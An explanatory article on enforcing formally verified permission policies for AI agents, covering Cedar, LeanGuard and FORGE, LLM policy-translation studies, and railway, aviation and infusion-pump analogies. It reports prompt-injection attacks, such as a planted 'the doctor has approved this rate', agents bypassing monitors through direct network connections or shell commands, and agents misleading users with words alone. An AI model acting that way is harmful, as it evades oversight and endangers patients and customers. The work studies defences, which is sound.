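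AWS sells a service, AgentCore Policy, that checks policies before they are put to use. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an administrator describes in ordinary language which tools an agent may call and when, and a language model drafts the rules in Cedar. The service first checks the draft against the tools' descriptions to make sure it refers only to tools and arguments that exist. Cedar Analysis then looks for rules that permit or refuse everything, or whose conditions can never be met, and the model corrects the draft. When the administrator tries to attach the policy to the gateway between the agent and its tools, the service analyses all the rules together and rejects the attachment if it finds an error.

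AWS gives examples of what these checks find. One refund rule can never apply because its writer used "and" instead of "or", so a customer must have both gold and platinum status. A discount rule applies to every order because it covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. The third example compares two versions of a policy. The new version adds a condition to an exception, which narrows the exception even though the change looks stricter. As a result, an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount that the old version blocked.

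A rule that holds rates above 200 mL/h can apply, doesn't apply to everything and refers to a real argument of a real tool, so only the comparison with a correct earlier version could reveal that the soft limit of 200 is wrong. AWS states that the feedback loop "significantly improves the accuracy" of the drafts, but publishes no figure. Prose explanations can also easily lose a boundary, as one in the same article does. According to that explanation, refunds over $500 will always be denied, but the rule permits only refunds below $500. A reader of the explanation can't tell what happens at exactly $500.

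### How often translations are wrong

Researchers outside Amazon have measured how well language models write Cedar, although not with AgentCore Policy. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models 375 written requirements, each with checks that a solver can decide. Some checks set an upper bound on what the policy may permit, and others require it to permit certain requests. In one example, finance managers may issue payments only during business hours, and the invoice must be approved unless the manager is on the company network. A natural-looking draft puts the exception in a second permit rule that omits the business-hours condition, so a manager on the company network can issue payments at midnight.

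GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the requirements, but its policies passed every check for only 33.6%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar for all of them, and its policies passed every check for 30.7%. Both models' policies failed more often by permitting too much, which is the more dangerous error. Astra's policies failed 35.7% of the checks against permitting too much and 20.3% of the checks against permitting too little. Opus 5's failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively.

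These results are from a single attempt with brief instructions, and a policy counts as wrong if it fails even one check. On average, both models passed over 70% of the checks for a requirement. A program that uses another language model generated the checks, and people reviewed only a sample, so a model may have lost points for a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence. Zhou and colleagues also left out requirements that depend on unrecorded history or on changes of state, which are probably harder to translate.

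Given the right checks, the solver can help with drafting. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on correct policies, and its first attempts passed every check for 42.9% of the requirements. The share rose to 64.0% when they let it try again with descriptions of its failed checks, plus example requests where available, compared with 45.3% when they told it only that it had failed.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives checks for a policy from its requirements. The system translates the requirements one sentence at a time, turning each into a small condition. A reviewer, who can be a person or a language model, approves or rejects each condition. The system then assembles the checks from the approved conditions before any model writes the policy. It also generates questions about possible gaps, such as whether a list of permitted cases is complete.

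They tested it on 200 requirements for which a conventional program had generated the correct policy from a structured description. With the same model, GPT-6-Luna, the results were:

| Method | Policies completed | Equivalent to the correct policy |
|---|---|---|
| the model writes the policy directly | 200 | 132 (66%) |
| AutoCedar | 197 | 178 (89%) |

A solver confirmed that all 197 of AutoCedar's completed policies passed their own checks, including the 19 that were wrong. In 17 of those 19, the checks required the policy to permit something that the correct policy refuses.

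A mistake in the vocabulary can be just as hard to detect. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, band members may download tracks from their own album. If the system records only that a user is a "band member", the rule lets members of any band download those tracks, and no later check can reveal the mistake. On the ward, a rule that requires confirmation from "a nurse" might likewise accept it from a nurse in another building.

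The 200 requirements are also clearer than real documents, because a language model wrote them from structured descriptions. Vatsa and colleagues therefore also used existing requirements for three other systems. For iTrust, a healthcare system, the policy that the model wrote directly gave the right decision on only 51 of the 189 requests that its own vocabulary could express. AutoCedar was right on 179 of 181. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested AutoCedar with people approving the conditions, so it is not known how many of the 19 errors a human reviewer would have caught. The work on RAISE and the work on AutoCedar share three authors, so they are not independent confirmations.

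### What a reviewer can look at

Most people who know what the ward needs can't read Cedar, so one solution is to translate the rule back into English. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) does this for each extracted rule, then uses a separate language model call to check whether the translation has the same meaning as the original sentence. If it doesn't, a person reviews the rule next to its sentence. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also identifies which translation step failed and repairs only that step.

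A fluent explanation can still be misleading. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models can explain a policy consistently but fail to reconstruct an equivalent one. The English version of the pump's faulty hold rule might be "rates between 20 and 40 need a nurse's confirmation". A head nurse and a language model acting as judge would both approve this sentence, although it leaves unclear what happens at 40.

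Concrete requests are harder to misread than formulas. The hospital could have two people, or two different models, formalize the same guideline separately, and then ask the solver for a request on which the drafts differ. If one draft has r < 40 in the hold rule and the other has r ≤ 40, the solver returns an unconfirmed request for exactly 40 mL/h. The head nurse can decide that case without reading a formula. If both drafts contain the same misreading, the solver will find no difference, so she should also see a few requests just below, at and just above each limit.

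## Proving and testing the policy engine

A solver can show that the hospital's written policy never permits an unconfirmed rate of 30 mL/h. But the pump's rate depends on a program, the policy engine, which may apply the rules differently from the formulas the solver checked. For example, if the engine stops at the first permit rule that matches, the kidney unit's prohibition has no effect. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the engine follows the policy.

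### What a proof assistant checks

Engineers call an engine verified when they have proved that its decisions match the policy's stated meaning in every decision context. They write the proof in a proof assistant, a program in which they define the engine, state a theorem about it and build the proof from steps called tactics. The kernel, a small part of the program, checks every step. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* explains that users of the proof assistant Lean need to trust only this kernel. A faulty tactic or a mistake in someone else's library makes a proof fail, but can't get a false theorem accepted.

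Each SMT query in the previous section covered only one policy or a pair of policies. A theorem about the engine can cover every possible policy, but a person usually has to find the proof, whereas an SMT solver runs automatically.

The engine computes the operator SINCE from one stored bit instead of searching the log, so one thing to prove is that this bit always matches the operator's definition. Both give "false" for an empty log. If they agree after n events, the update rule makes them agree after n + 1. By induction, they agree for logs of every length, which no finite number of tests could show.

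### Cedar's theorem about forbid rules

Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar's engine in Lean. The model is a working program and also serves as the specification of the language. Put in words, it decides as follows:

```
forbids = all forbid rules that the request satisfies
permits = all permit rules that the request satisfies
result  = Allow if forbids is empty and permits is not; otherwise Deny
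```

According to the theorem, if a policy contains a forbid rule that the request satisfies, the result is Deny, whatever the request, the records and the other rules. The proof takes three steps:

1. The tactic `intro` assumes that such a rule exists. For the pump, this could be R3, the kidney unit's rule, when the agent requests 30 mL/h for a patient with failing kidneys.
2. The tactic `unfold` replaces the name of the engine's function with its definition, the three lines above.
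3. The tactic `simp` simplifies the result with the help of a smaller theorem, which states that a satisfied forbid rule makes the list `forbids` non-empty. The condition for Allow is then false, so only Deny remains.

Anyone who reads the three lines can see that the theorem is true, but the proof becomes useful when a developer later adds a shortcut that breaks the property. Lean then rejects the old proof, and AWS doesn't release a new version of Cedar until the model, the proofs and the tests are up to date.

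Other theorems about Cedar are less obvious. To save time, the engine evaluates only the rules that could be relevant to a request, and a mistake in this selection could silently drop R3. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that the selected rules always give the same decision as the full set. Their longest proof shows that a rule the validator accepts never causes a type error when the engine evaluates it. It has 4,686 lines and took 18 person-days. While working on proofs about the validator, they found four bugs in the validator, one of which could keep it running forever.

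The forbid theorem applies only to rules that the request satisfies, so it still holds when a missing kidney status makes Cedar ignore R3 and allow the request. Verification shows that the engine follows the language's defined semantics, which can be wrong for a hospital.

### Comparing the model with the program that runs

The Lean model has about 1,700 lines and never decides a real request. Cedar's users run a separate program of about 15,700 lines of Rust, built for speed and helpful error messages. Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to avoid having two programs. One was to prove the Rust code correct directly, but the tools for doing so could not yet handle much of Rust's standard library. The other was to have Lean translate the model into C code and run that in production, but few developers know Lean, the generated code is hard to debug, and a bug in the translation could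 create a security hole.

Differential random testing checks the two programs against each other. A generator produces a policy, a set of records and a request, and both programs decide on the request. If the decisions differ, at least one program has a bug. AWS runs each kind of test for six hours a day, covering millions of inputs for most kinds.

Completely random inputs would be nearly useless, because most rules would refer to attributes that don't exist and both programs would just report errors. One generator therefore creates a list of attributes, then records that fit the list, then rules and requests that use them. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions it produced were simply "true" or "false". In a newer generator, these constants made up 9.7% of the true-or-false expressions.

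Random testing found 21 bugs. Ten were disagreements between the model and the Rust program. Tests of the Rust program alone, such as printing a rule and reading it back, found the other 11. The error was sometimes in the model, which in one case rejected a valid internet address.

The generated tests also missed bugs. The most worrying was in the Rust program's implementation of the operator `in`, which determines whether a user belongs to a group, such as the nurses on a ward. Random tests can easily miss a bug that very few inputs trigger. Suppose an engine errs only at exactly 40.0 mL/h and only for one drug. With 10,000 possible rates and 100,000 drugs, a purely random request triggers the error once in a billion tries on average, so a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A hospital that tests its own engine should therefore add requests at and around each limit.

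### LeanGuard's rules and evidence

In LeanGuard, the Lean code that Sankar and colleagues proved correct is also the code that decides, so there is no second program to compare. Users still have to trust Lean's compiler, which was one of the reasons the Cedar team decided against this approach. LeanGuard has three kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Condition for allowing a call | The pump |
|---|---|---|
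| permit | at least one holds | the rate is within the doctor's order |
| requirement | every one that applies holds | above 20 mL/h, a nurse has confirmed this request |
| forbid | none that applies holds | the rate is above 25 mL/h and the kidneys are failing |

With p, r and f for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply in the decision context c, the decision is:

```
allow(c)  ⇔  (p₁(c) ∨ p₂(c) ∨ ...)
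             ∧ r₁(c) ∧ r₂(c) ∧ ...
             ∧ ¬f₁(c) ∧ ¬f₂(c) ∧ ...
             ∧ every relevant part evaluated without an error
```

The last line makes the engine fail closed. If a nurse has confirmed 30 mL/h but the kidney status is missing, the permit and the requirement hold, but the forbid rule can't be evaluated. LeanGuard therefore denies the request, which Cedar would allow.

LeanGuard has no separate hold decision. It denies an unconfirmed request, and the agent has to obtain confirmation and resubmit it. The agent therefore has to keep track of the request, which a monitor would do more reliably.

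The rules use only trusted evidence. An adapter, a program written for each application, copies the relevant records from the application's database, and the monitor keeps its own log of earlier events. LeanGuard treats the agent's call as untrusted data and never accepts text in a tool's output as evidence, so the planted sentence "the doctor has approved this rate" has no effect. A confirmation must come through a trusted screen, applies to one exact action in one recorded state, and can be used only once.

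### The soundness theorem and its two assumptions

Sankar and colleagues gave the rule language an independent meaning in LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic. They proved LeanGuard sound, meaning that whenever it allows a call, the decision context satisfies the policy under this meaning. They also proved the converse, that LeanGuard never denies a call the policy allows. Soundness alone would not rule out an engine that denied every call. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so they add no time to a call. A script also rejects any theorem that relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

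The theorem is about decisions, and what matters on the ward is what happens to the pump. To conclude that the agent can't do anything the policy denies, two assumptions are needed:

- **Faithful observations:** the evidence matches the real state of the application.
- **Complete mediation:** every call with consequences passes through the monitor.

Neither assumption concerns the language model, which may be confused, manipulated or hostile. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a monitor that bases its decisions on the proposed event, the earlier events and a written contract. Its assumptions also concern mediation and how the system extracts events from the agent's actions. The hospital therefore has to look for failures mainly in the adapter and the connections to the pump.

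### LeanGuard in simulated customer service

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company under written company rules. A language model drafted the formal rules and people corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks three times: without a guard, with LeanGuard refusing without explanation, and with LeanGuard also naming the failed rule and adding a hint.

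| | No guard | Bare refusals | Refusals with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| conversations in which a model acting as judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, or 2%. The true number may be higher, because a replay can't show whether a customer had agreed to an action. With the guard on, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, and none of them ran. As the researchers point out, this result follows from the design, but it also confirms that nothing went wrong between the engine and the tools in this test.

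The loss with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the smaller loss with reasons could be (p = 0.21). The smaller loss averages a 7.9-point fall in the shop and rises of about 2.5 points in each of the other companies. In a further test of one model with four runs per task, success in the shop fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One possible cause is a rule that allows only one modification per order, which is stricter than the shop's written policy and stopped 158 calls.

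Sankar and colleagues also ran Progent and ToolSafe, a guard that uses a language model to inspect calls. Violations took effect in 2.6% of conversations with Progent and 1.6% with ToolSafe, and neither rate differs significantly from the 2.0% without a guard. However, the violations are breaches of LeanGuard's rules, which Progent and ToolSafe were not enforcing, so the comparison provides little evidence of how good they are.

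### A read-only policy against attacks

DTap is a benchmark of attacks on agents. A direct attack addresses a harmful instruction to the agent, and an indirect attack plants one in data that the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues used seven of its 14 areas and gave the agent permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything. All LeanGuard results below come from runs in which refusals included reasons.

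| Area | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded, without → with LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| all seven | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

The overall success rate of indirect attacks fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. In the finance row, a policy that blocks every trade stops fraudulent trades along with the ones customers want, which is predictable without any proof about the engine. The telecom row is better evidence because ordinary tasks there rarely need to change anything, and the agent performed them as well as before. But telecom is only one area, and its result doesn't show how many attacks would succeed under a policy that permits useful changes.

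Of the 1,918 ordinary cases that the agent solved only without the guard, 992 involved LeanGuard denying the registration of a patient, which made every later step fail. In another 810, the agent needed to make a change that it had no permission to make. Excluding the medical area, the guard reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 60.2% to 24.3% and completion of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5%. These percentages leave out episodes that the benchmark could not score, which made up about one in seven episodes with the guard.

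### What agents do after a refusal

On τ²-bench, agents often repeated the same call when a refusal gave no reason. Giving reasons reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also helped agents recover refused actions, that is, meet the missing requirement and then carry out the action. Agents recovered 5.5% of refused actions (34 of 620) without reasons and 9.1% (48 of 526) with them. The improvement is probably real (p = 0.02), but even with reasons, more than 90% of refused actions were not recovered. Some of these should not have been recovered, because the policy ruled them out.

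Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a permissible version of a refused call. The search tries up to 32 versions with different arguments and returns one only with a proof that the policy allows it. They replayed all 1,613 policy refusals. Only 252 of these were due to argument values, while the rest needed other changes, such as a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval. Lean found a permissible version for 88 of the 252, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these versions sent a refund to the original payment method.

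The agents never received these repairs, so it is unknown whether they would have helped. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, while only 7 of the other 66 did. The difference is encouraging, but an agent that finds the right correction is probably doing better at the task anyway.

For a pump, such repairs are risky. Suppose the doctor ordered 4.5 mL/h and the agent requests 45. The hospital's original three-line policy doesn't refer to the doctor's order, so Lean could prove that 20 mL/h is permitted. LeanGuard requires a condition defining which changes preserve the user's intention, but somebody has to write that condition, and the proof can't show that it captures what the doctor wanted. A repaired rate should therefore go back to a person as a suggestion.

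### FORGE: the assumptions as a contract

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumptions about evidence part of the design. Its system, FORGE, has a contract between the monitor and its environment. The environment must supply correct facts about every event the policy refers to, including which events influenced which others. If it does, the monitor's decisions are guaranteed to match the policy. The contract gives the hospital specific facts to check instead of a general demand for "faithful observations".

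FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events that may depend on it. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's document and a secret file, then tries to email someone outside the company. The policy follows the arrows back from the email to both sources and blocks the email. A chronological list of events would not be enough when several agents work at once, because one event can precede another without influencing it.

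If the graph lacks an arrow, the policy can miss the secret file. Palumbo and colleagues consider extra arrows harmless because they can only lead to more blocking, which is true of the email rule but not of every rule in their paper. One of their policies permits access to a US Food and Drug Administration database if the request depends on an approval. An extra arrow from an approval could permit a request that nobody approved. The policy limits this danger by accepting only approvals from the same agent session. A hospital that writes "permit if the request depends on a nurse's confirmation" would need a similar restriction, and preferably a confirmation tied to the exact request.

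The proofs also differ in what they cover. LeanGuard's theorem covers the program that evaluates the rules, while FORGE's monitor is one of the components its users have to trust. FORGE evaluates its rules with Soufflé, an existing engine for the logic language Datalog.

FORGE's test results, like LeanGuard's, depend on the policy. Without FORGE, five agents working together to study drug side effects accessed FDA data without authorization 40 times in 15 trials. With FORGE they never did, and all 15 answers were still correct. On AgentDojo, where the agent already received a reminder of the user's request after each tool output, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy in the same engine reduced task completion to 33.2%.

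FORGE raised average success from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks of τ²-bench and from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks. LeanGuard lowered success on the shop tasks. The FORGE and LeanGuard tests used different models and different translations of the company rules, so the results don't show which engine is better. They show only that enforcement doesn't have to reduce success.

### What no such proof covers

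A verified engine still enforces a wrong policy, as the soft limit of 200 showed. Its proofs also don't establish that the evidence is true. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model simulated the trusted screen on which customers confirm actions, and it made mistakes. In one case the recorded approval omitted the customer's limit on the payment. Sankar and colleagues exclude the step from conversation to recorded consent from their guarantee. A hospital should therefore have the nurse press a button next to the exact rate rather than let a program infer her consent from what she writes.

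Some systems rely on a language model for nearly all their evidence. *QUADSENTINEL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) translates policies into logical rules such as "never publish sensitive information", but a model classifies text as sensitive or not at run time. If the model misses a password, the system applies the rule correctly to a false fact, and the rule doesn't block the publication. An attacker may also have written part of the text the model reads, so *QUADSENTINEL* separates instructions from data and removes phrases that look like instructions. This reduces the risk but doesn't make the facts trustworthy in LeanGuard's sense.

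Complete mediation can fail in less visible ways than a second cable to the pump. FORGE intercepts tool calls from several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries, but Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that code can bypass it by opening a network connection directly. A monitor may also intercept a call but cannot determine what the call will do. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls for this reason. Almost half were general shell commands, which can start any program. The pump agent is better off with one narrow tool that sets a rate, and no shell or pump password.

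Finally, an agent can do harm with words alone. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite it, and in 158 of them it allowed no call at all. The harm was in the agent's answer, such as a wrong bill amount, a request for passport details under a false pretext or a manipulated diagnosis. On the ward, the agent could tell the nurse that the doctor has just ordered 35 mL/h when the order is for 25 mL/h. If she believes it and confirms, the engine receives a genuine confirmation. A rule that compares the rate with the recorded order would still stop this request. Where no such rule exists, her only protection is a confirmation screen that takes its facts from the record rather than the agent.

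## Permission logic in railways, aircraft and infusion pumps

The systems tested so far are at most a few years old. Railways, airliners and infusion pumps have enforced permissions for much longer, and their accidents show which parts of the logic cause trouble.

### One route through a station

A train may enter the next stretch of track only with an authority, such as a green signal or a message to the driver's cab. Without one it has to stop, so the default is to refuse. The interlocking, part of the signalling system, determines which authorities can exist at the same time. *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (2019) describes its fundamental role as preventing a signaller from setting a conflicting route. The first interlockings were mechanical. Pulling the lever for one route locked the levers for conflicting routes, so a signaller could not set one by mistake.

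Suppose trains from the north and from the east reach platform 1 over the same points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. A signaller requests the north route:

1. The interlocking checks that no conflicting route is locked and that the track along the north route is empty.
2. It moves the points and waits until sensors confirm their position.
3. It locks the points and the route, so that no other request can move them.
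4. It turns the signal green, which gives the driver the authority to proceed.
5. The signal returns to red as the train passes, and the interlocking releases the track once the train has left it.

If the east route is already locked, the request fails at step 1. The train is on hold while the points are moving. Step 4 is the permit. Simple systems release the whole route at the end. Others release it piece by piece behind the train, which lets more trains through but makes the logic harder to verify.

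The signaller can also cancel the route. The signal then turns red at once, but the driver may be too close to stop. A train at 100 km/h that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs about 56 seconds and 770 metres. If the interlocking released the points immediately, they could move under the train, or a train from the east could get a green signal for the same platform. The interlocking therefore keeps a cancelled route locked until the train has either stopped or gone through. It does this by waiting a set time, for example two minutes, unless it can establish that no train was approaching. The pump's monitor has the same problem when the agent withdraws a request after the command has gone out.

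### A proof that misses the timer

The property that engineers most want to prove about an interlocking is that it never locks two conflicting routes at the same time. A simplified interlocking needs only two operations:

```
property    no two conflicting routes are both locked

lock(r)     allowed only if no route that conflicts with r is locked
            effect: r becomes locked
cancel(r)   effect: r is no longer locked
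```

No route is locked at the start, so the property holds. If it holds before lock(r), any new conflict would have to involve r, and the condition on lock(r) rules that out. Cancelling only removes a lock, so it can't create a conflict. By induction, the property holds after any number of operations.

The proof is correct, but this interlocking is unsafe because it has no timer. A signaller can cancel the north route in front of a moving train and lock the east route a second later. The two routes are never locked at the same time, yet two trains are heading for the same points. To detect this flaw, engineers have to state the property in terms of trains: they never collide, never derail on points that move beneath them, and never run through points set against them. Proving this property requires a model of how trains move, including how long they take to stop.

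### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

The Paris transport operator RATP began using formal methods in the 1980s because of SACEM, its first computerized system for automatic train protection. The code already existed, so RATP had a formal model made from it in Z, a mathematical notation. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that this work uncovered about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989.

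For the driverless line 14, which opened in 1998, the developers used the B method to write the safety-critical software with proofs from the start. In this method, an engineer first describes what the software must do and which properties must always hold, then adds detail in steps until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. At each step, a tool generates proof obligations, which are small theorems like the one about lock(r). Proving them shows that the new version preserves the properties and agrees with the previous version.

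The developers wrote about 110,000 lines of B, from which they produced 86,000 lines of Ada. A mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, reports 27,800 proof obligations. The tool proved all but 8.1% of them automatically. People had to guide the remaining proofs, about 2,250, which took 7.1 person-months, or roughly 15 proofs per person per working day. Bonvoisin gives 150,000 lines of Ada instead of 86,000, perhaps because the two counts cover different parts of the system.

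The developers report that later tests and operation revealed no bugs in the proven software. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) similarly claims that the software continues to guarantee safety and reliability. CLEARSY sells the proof tool, so it has an interest in making this claim, but a serious failure on a busy metro line would be hard to hide. The record is good evidence that proofs can work for a program of this size, but the same team also specified and tested the system with unusual care, so we can't tell from it how much of the success is due to the proofs.

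Proofs about the logic also depend on correct inputs from the equipment. At Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a technician had left an old wire in place during rewiring. It fed current to a relay that should have lost power whenever a train was on the track ahead. A signal therefore failed to turn red behind a stationary train, and 35 people died in the collision that followed. Railway circuits normally fail closed, because a broken wire cuts the current and turns the signal red, but this design doesn't protect against current from the wrong source.

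Much of the checking today is done on data rather than programs. The same interlocking software can serve many stations, but engineers prepare a separate set of routes, points and conditions for each one. *Formal verification of railway interlocking and its safety case* (Romanovsky, Iliasov and colleagues, 2022) describes SafeCap, a toolset that verifies the data signalling engineers have written. Other researchers translate station data automatically into models for a model checker, although large stations can have too many states for the standard search. Similarly, a hospital that used one verified policy engine on many wards would still have to check each ward's rules.

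### Limits that a pilot can and can't exceed

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely. Modern airliners have computers between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces on the wings and tail, and these computers can keep the aircraft inside its envelope. Airbus and Boeing have made different choices about whether the pilot or the computers have final authority.

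In normal operation, an Airbus A320 enforces hard limits on bank and load. It will not bank beyond 67 degrees or load its structure beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. The bank limit on a Boeing 777 is soft. The control wheel starts to push back when the bank exceeds 35 degrees, but the pilot can continue by pushing harder, and that physical effort takes the place of a confirmation.

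Hard limits are most clearly justified when there is no time to think. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will produce about the steepest climb the aircraft can manage without stalling. Without the limit, the pilot would have to find the steepest safe climb by feel, and could lose control by pulling slightly too hard.

The argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over above the Pacific and fell more than nine kilometres. Its crew pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, which bent the wings, and then landed in San Francisco. Supporters of the Boeing approach argue that an aircraft with a hard limit of 2.5 times the force of gravity might have hit the sea. But a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the roll that started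 the dive.

A limit that acts on false data can cause an accident by itself. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent wrong values for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. To reduce this danger, Airbus aircraft drop some of their protections when too many sensors fail or disagree, but pilots must then notice which mode the aircraft is in.

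The Boeing solution would be a poor model for an AI agent. Force works as a test because the pilot feels it, can't easily apply it by accident and risks his own life if he is wrong. A program can repeat a request a thousand times without effort. If an agent could override the pump's soft limit by repeating its request, the limit would only delay it.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Two devices that help it slow down worked only under certain conditions. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect part of the engines' thrust forwards. The logic came to two lines:

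```
spoilers    if both main shock absorbers are compressed,
            or the wheels on both main legs turn faster than 72 knots
reversers   if both main shock absorbers are compressed
```

The logic was meant to permit braking on the ground and prevent it in the air, where it can be fatal. In 1991, a thrust reverser opened on a climbing Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. The logic counted a shock absorber as compressed under a load of at least 6,300 kg.

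The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also lowered the right wing to counter a crosswind. By the time they landed, the wind had shifted to an 18-knot tailwind, above the 10-knot limit. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

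During those nine seconds, the condition on the shock absorbers was false because the left one wasn't compressed. The condition on wheel speed didn't release the spoilers either. The pilots selected full reverse thrust after about four seconds, but nothing happened for another five. The wheel brakes also depended on wheel speed and began to work only about four seconds after the left wheels touched down.

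The recorders show an average deceleration of about 2.1 m/s² once braking had begun. Dividing the square of the speed by twice this value gives a rough idea of how much runway the aircraft needed at each point:

| Event | Speed | Runway left | Needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| right wheels touch down | 87 m/s | 2,030 m | about 1,820 m |
| pilots select reverse thrust | 84 m/s | 1,690 m | about 1,700 m |
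| left wheels touch down | 79 m/s | 1,275 m | about 1,490 m |

On this estimate, the aircraft could just have stopped if braking had begun within about four seconds of the first contact, roughly when the pilots selected reverse thrust. By the time the left wheels touched down, it was too late to stop. The estimate does not account for weaker braking on a wet runway at high speed, so the real margin may have been smaller. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end. The training captain and one passenger died.

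The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the crew could see the tailwind on their instruments and could still have abandoned the landing. The investigators added that the design had limited the use of the braking systems and that the crew could not override the lock-out in an emergency.

The spoilers and reversers worked as specified. A proof that the computers followed these two lines would have succeeded, and the sensor on the left leg correctly indicated that its shock absorber wasn't compressed. The mistake was to treat "both shock absorbers are compressed" as equivalent to "the aircraft is on the ground". The two conditions usually hold together, but not when an aircraft is rolling on one leg at 160 knots. In the terms used for the pump, the pilots' command was on hold without a deadline, and nobody had the power to release it.

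Current A320s handle this uncertainty better. If the pilot selects reverse thrust while only one shock absorber is compressed, the spoilers rise part of the way. This reduces the wing's lift, so the other landing gear leg settles onto the runway and the spoilers can then extend fully. The partial extension is mild enough to be acceptable if the aircraft is still flying, and it helps establish whether the aircraft has landed.

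### How often nurses override soft limits

For years, hospitals have used "smart" infusion pumps with a drug library that lists the hospital's soft and hard dose limits for each drug. A dose above a soft limit triggers an alert, which the nurse can override. If the dose is above a hard limit, the pump won't start the infusion until the nurse enters a different dose or stops using the library.

The largest count is in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. The data are from 2014 to 2020 and cover one type of pump, and the researchers work for its manufacturer, Baxter.

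| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions that used the library | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| hard limit | 2.5 | not possible |
| soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| large change of rate in one step | 20.3 | 97.8% |

In Souza and colleagues' data, more than nine in ten soft-limit alerts took up a nurse's time without changing the infusion. This override rate can't show that nurses ignore soft limits. Suppose nurses override 930 of 1,000 alerts and change the dose after the other 70. If exactly those 70 doses were wrong, the nurses caught every mistake. If 350 were wrong, they caught at most one in five, and under the values assumed earlier for the pump, asking them would no longer be worthwhile. Souza and colleagues had no information about the patients or drugs, so their data are consistent with both cases.

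Souza and colleagues also report that hard limits accounted for 68% of "good catches", alerts that led to reprogramming. But they count every attempt to exceed a hard limit as a good catch, which would include cases where a nurse responded by switching the library off and giving the same dose.

Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied one neonatal intensive care unit in more detail. Over three years, nurses overrode 79% of the 10,168 alerts for doses above a soft limit, and cancelled or changed the infusion after the other 2,093. The pumps also stopped 160 attempts to exceed a hard limit, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. Preventing a few such overdoses in newborns could justify a great many unnecessary alerts.

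Melton and colleagues examined 20 of the hard stops by hand and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses were probably running the pump fast to fill the tubing with the drug. Filling it at the normal rate takes an hour, which is too long when a baby needs the drug urgently. The limit was meant to protect the patient from an unsafe dose, but the pump applied it to any rate. Similarly, the Warsaw logic applied its conditions to an aircraft already on the runway.

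The alerts also came in clusters. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75% of them, including all 415 alerts for one painkiller. A nurse who has confirmed the same dose dozens of times will barely read the next alert. One remedy is to let one confirmation cover repeats of the same dose for the same patient until the order or the concentration changes.

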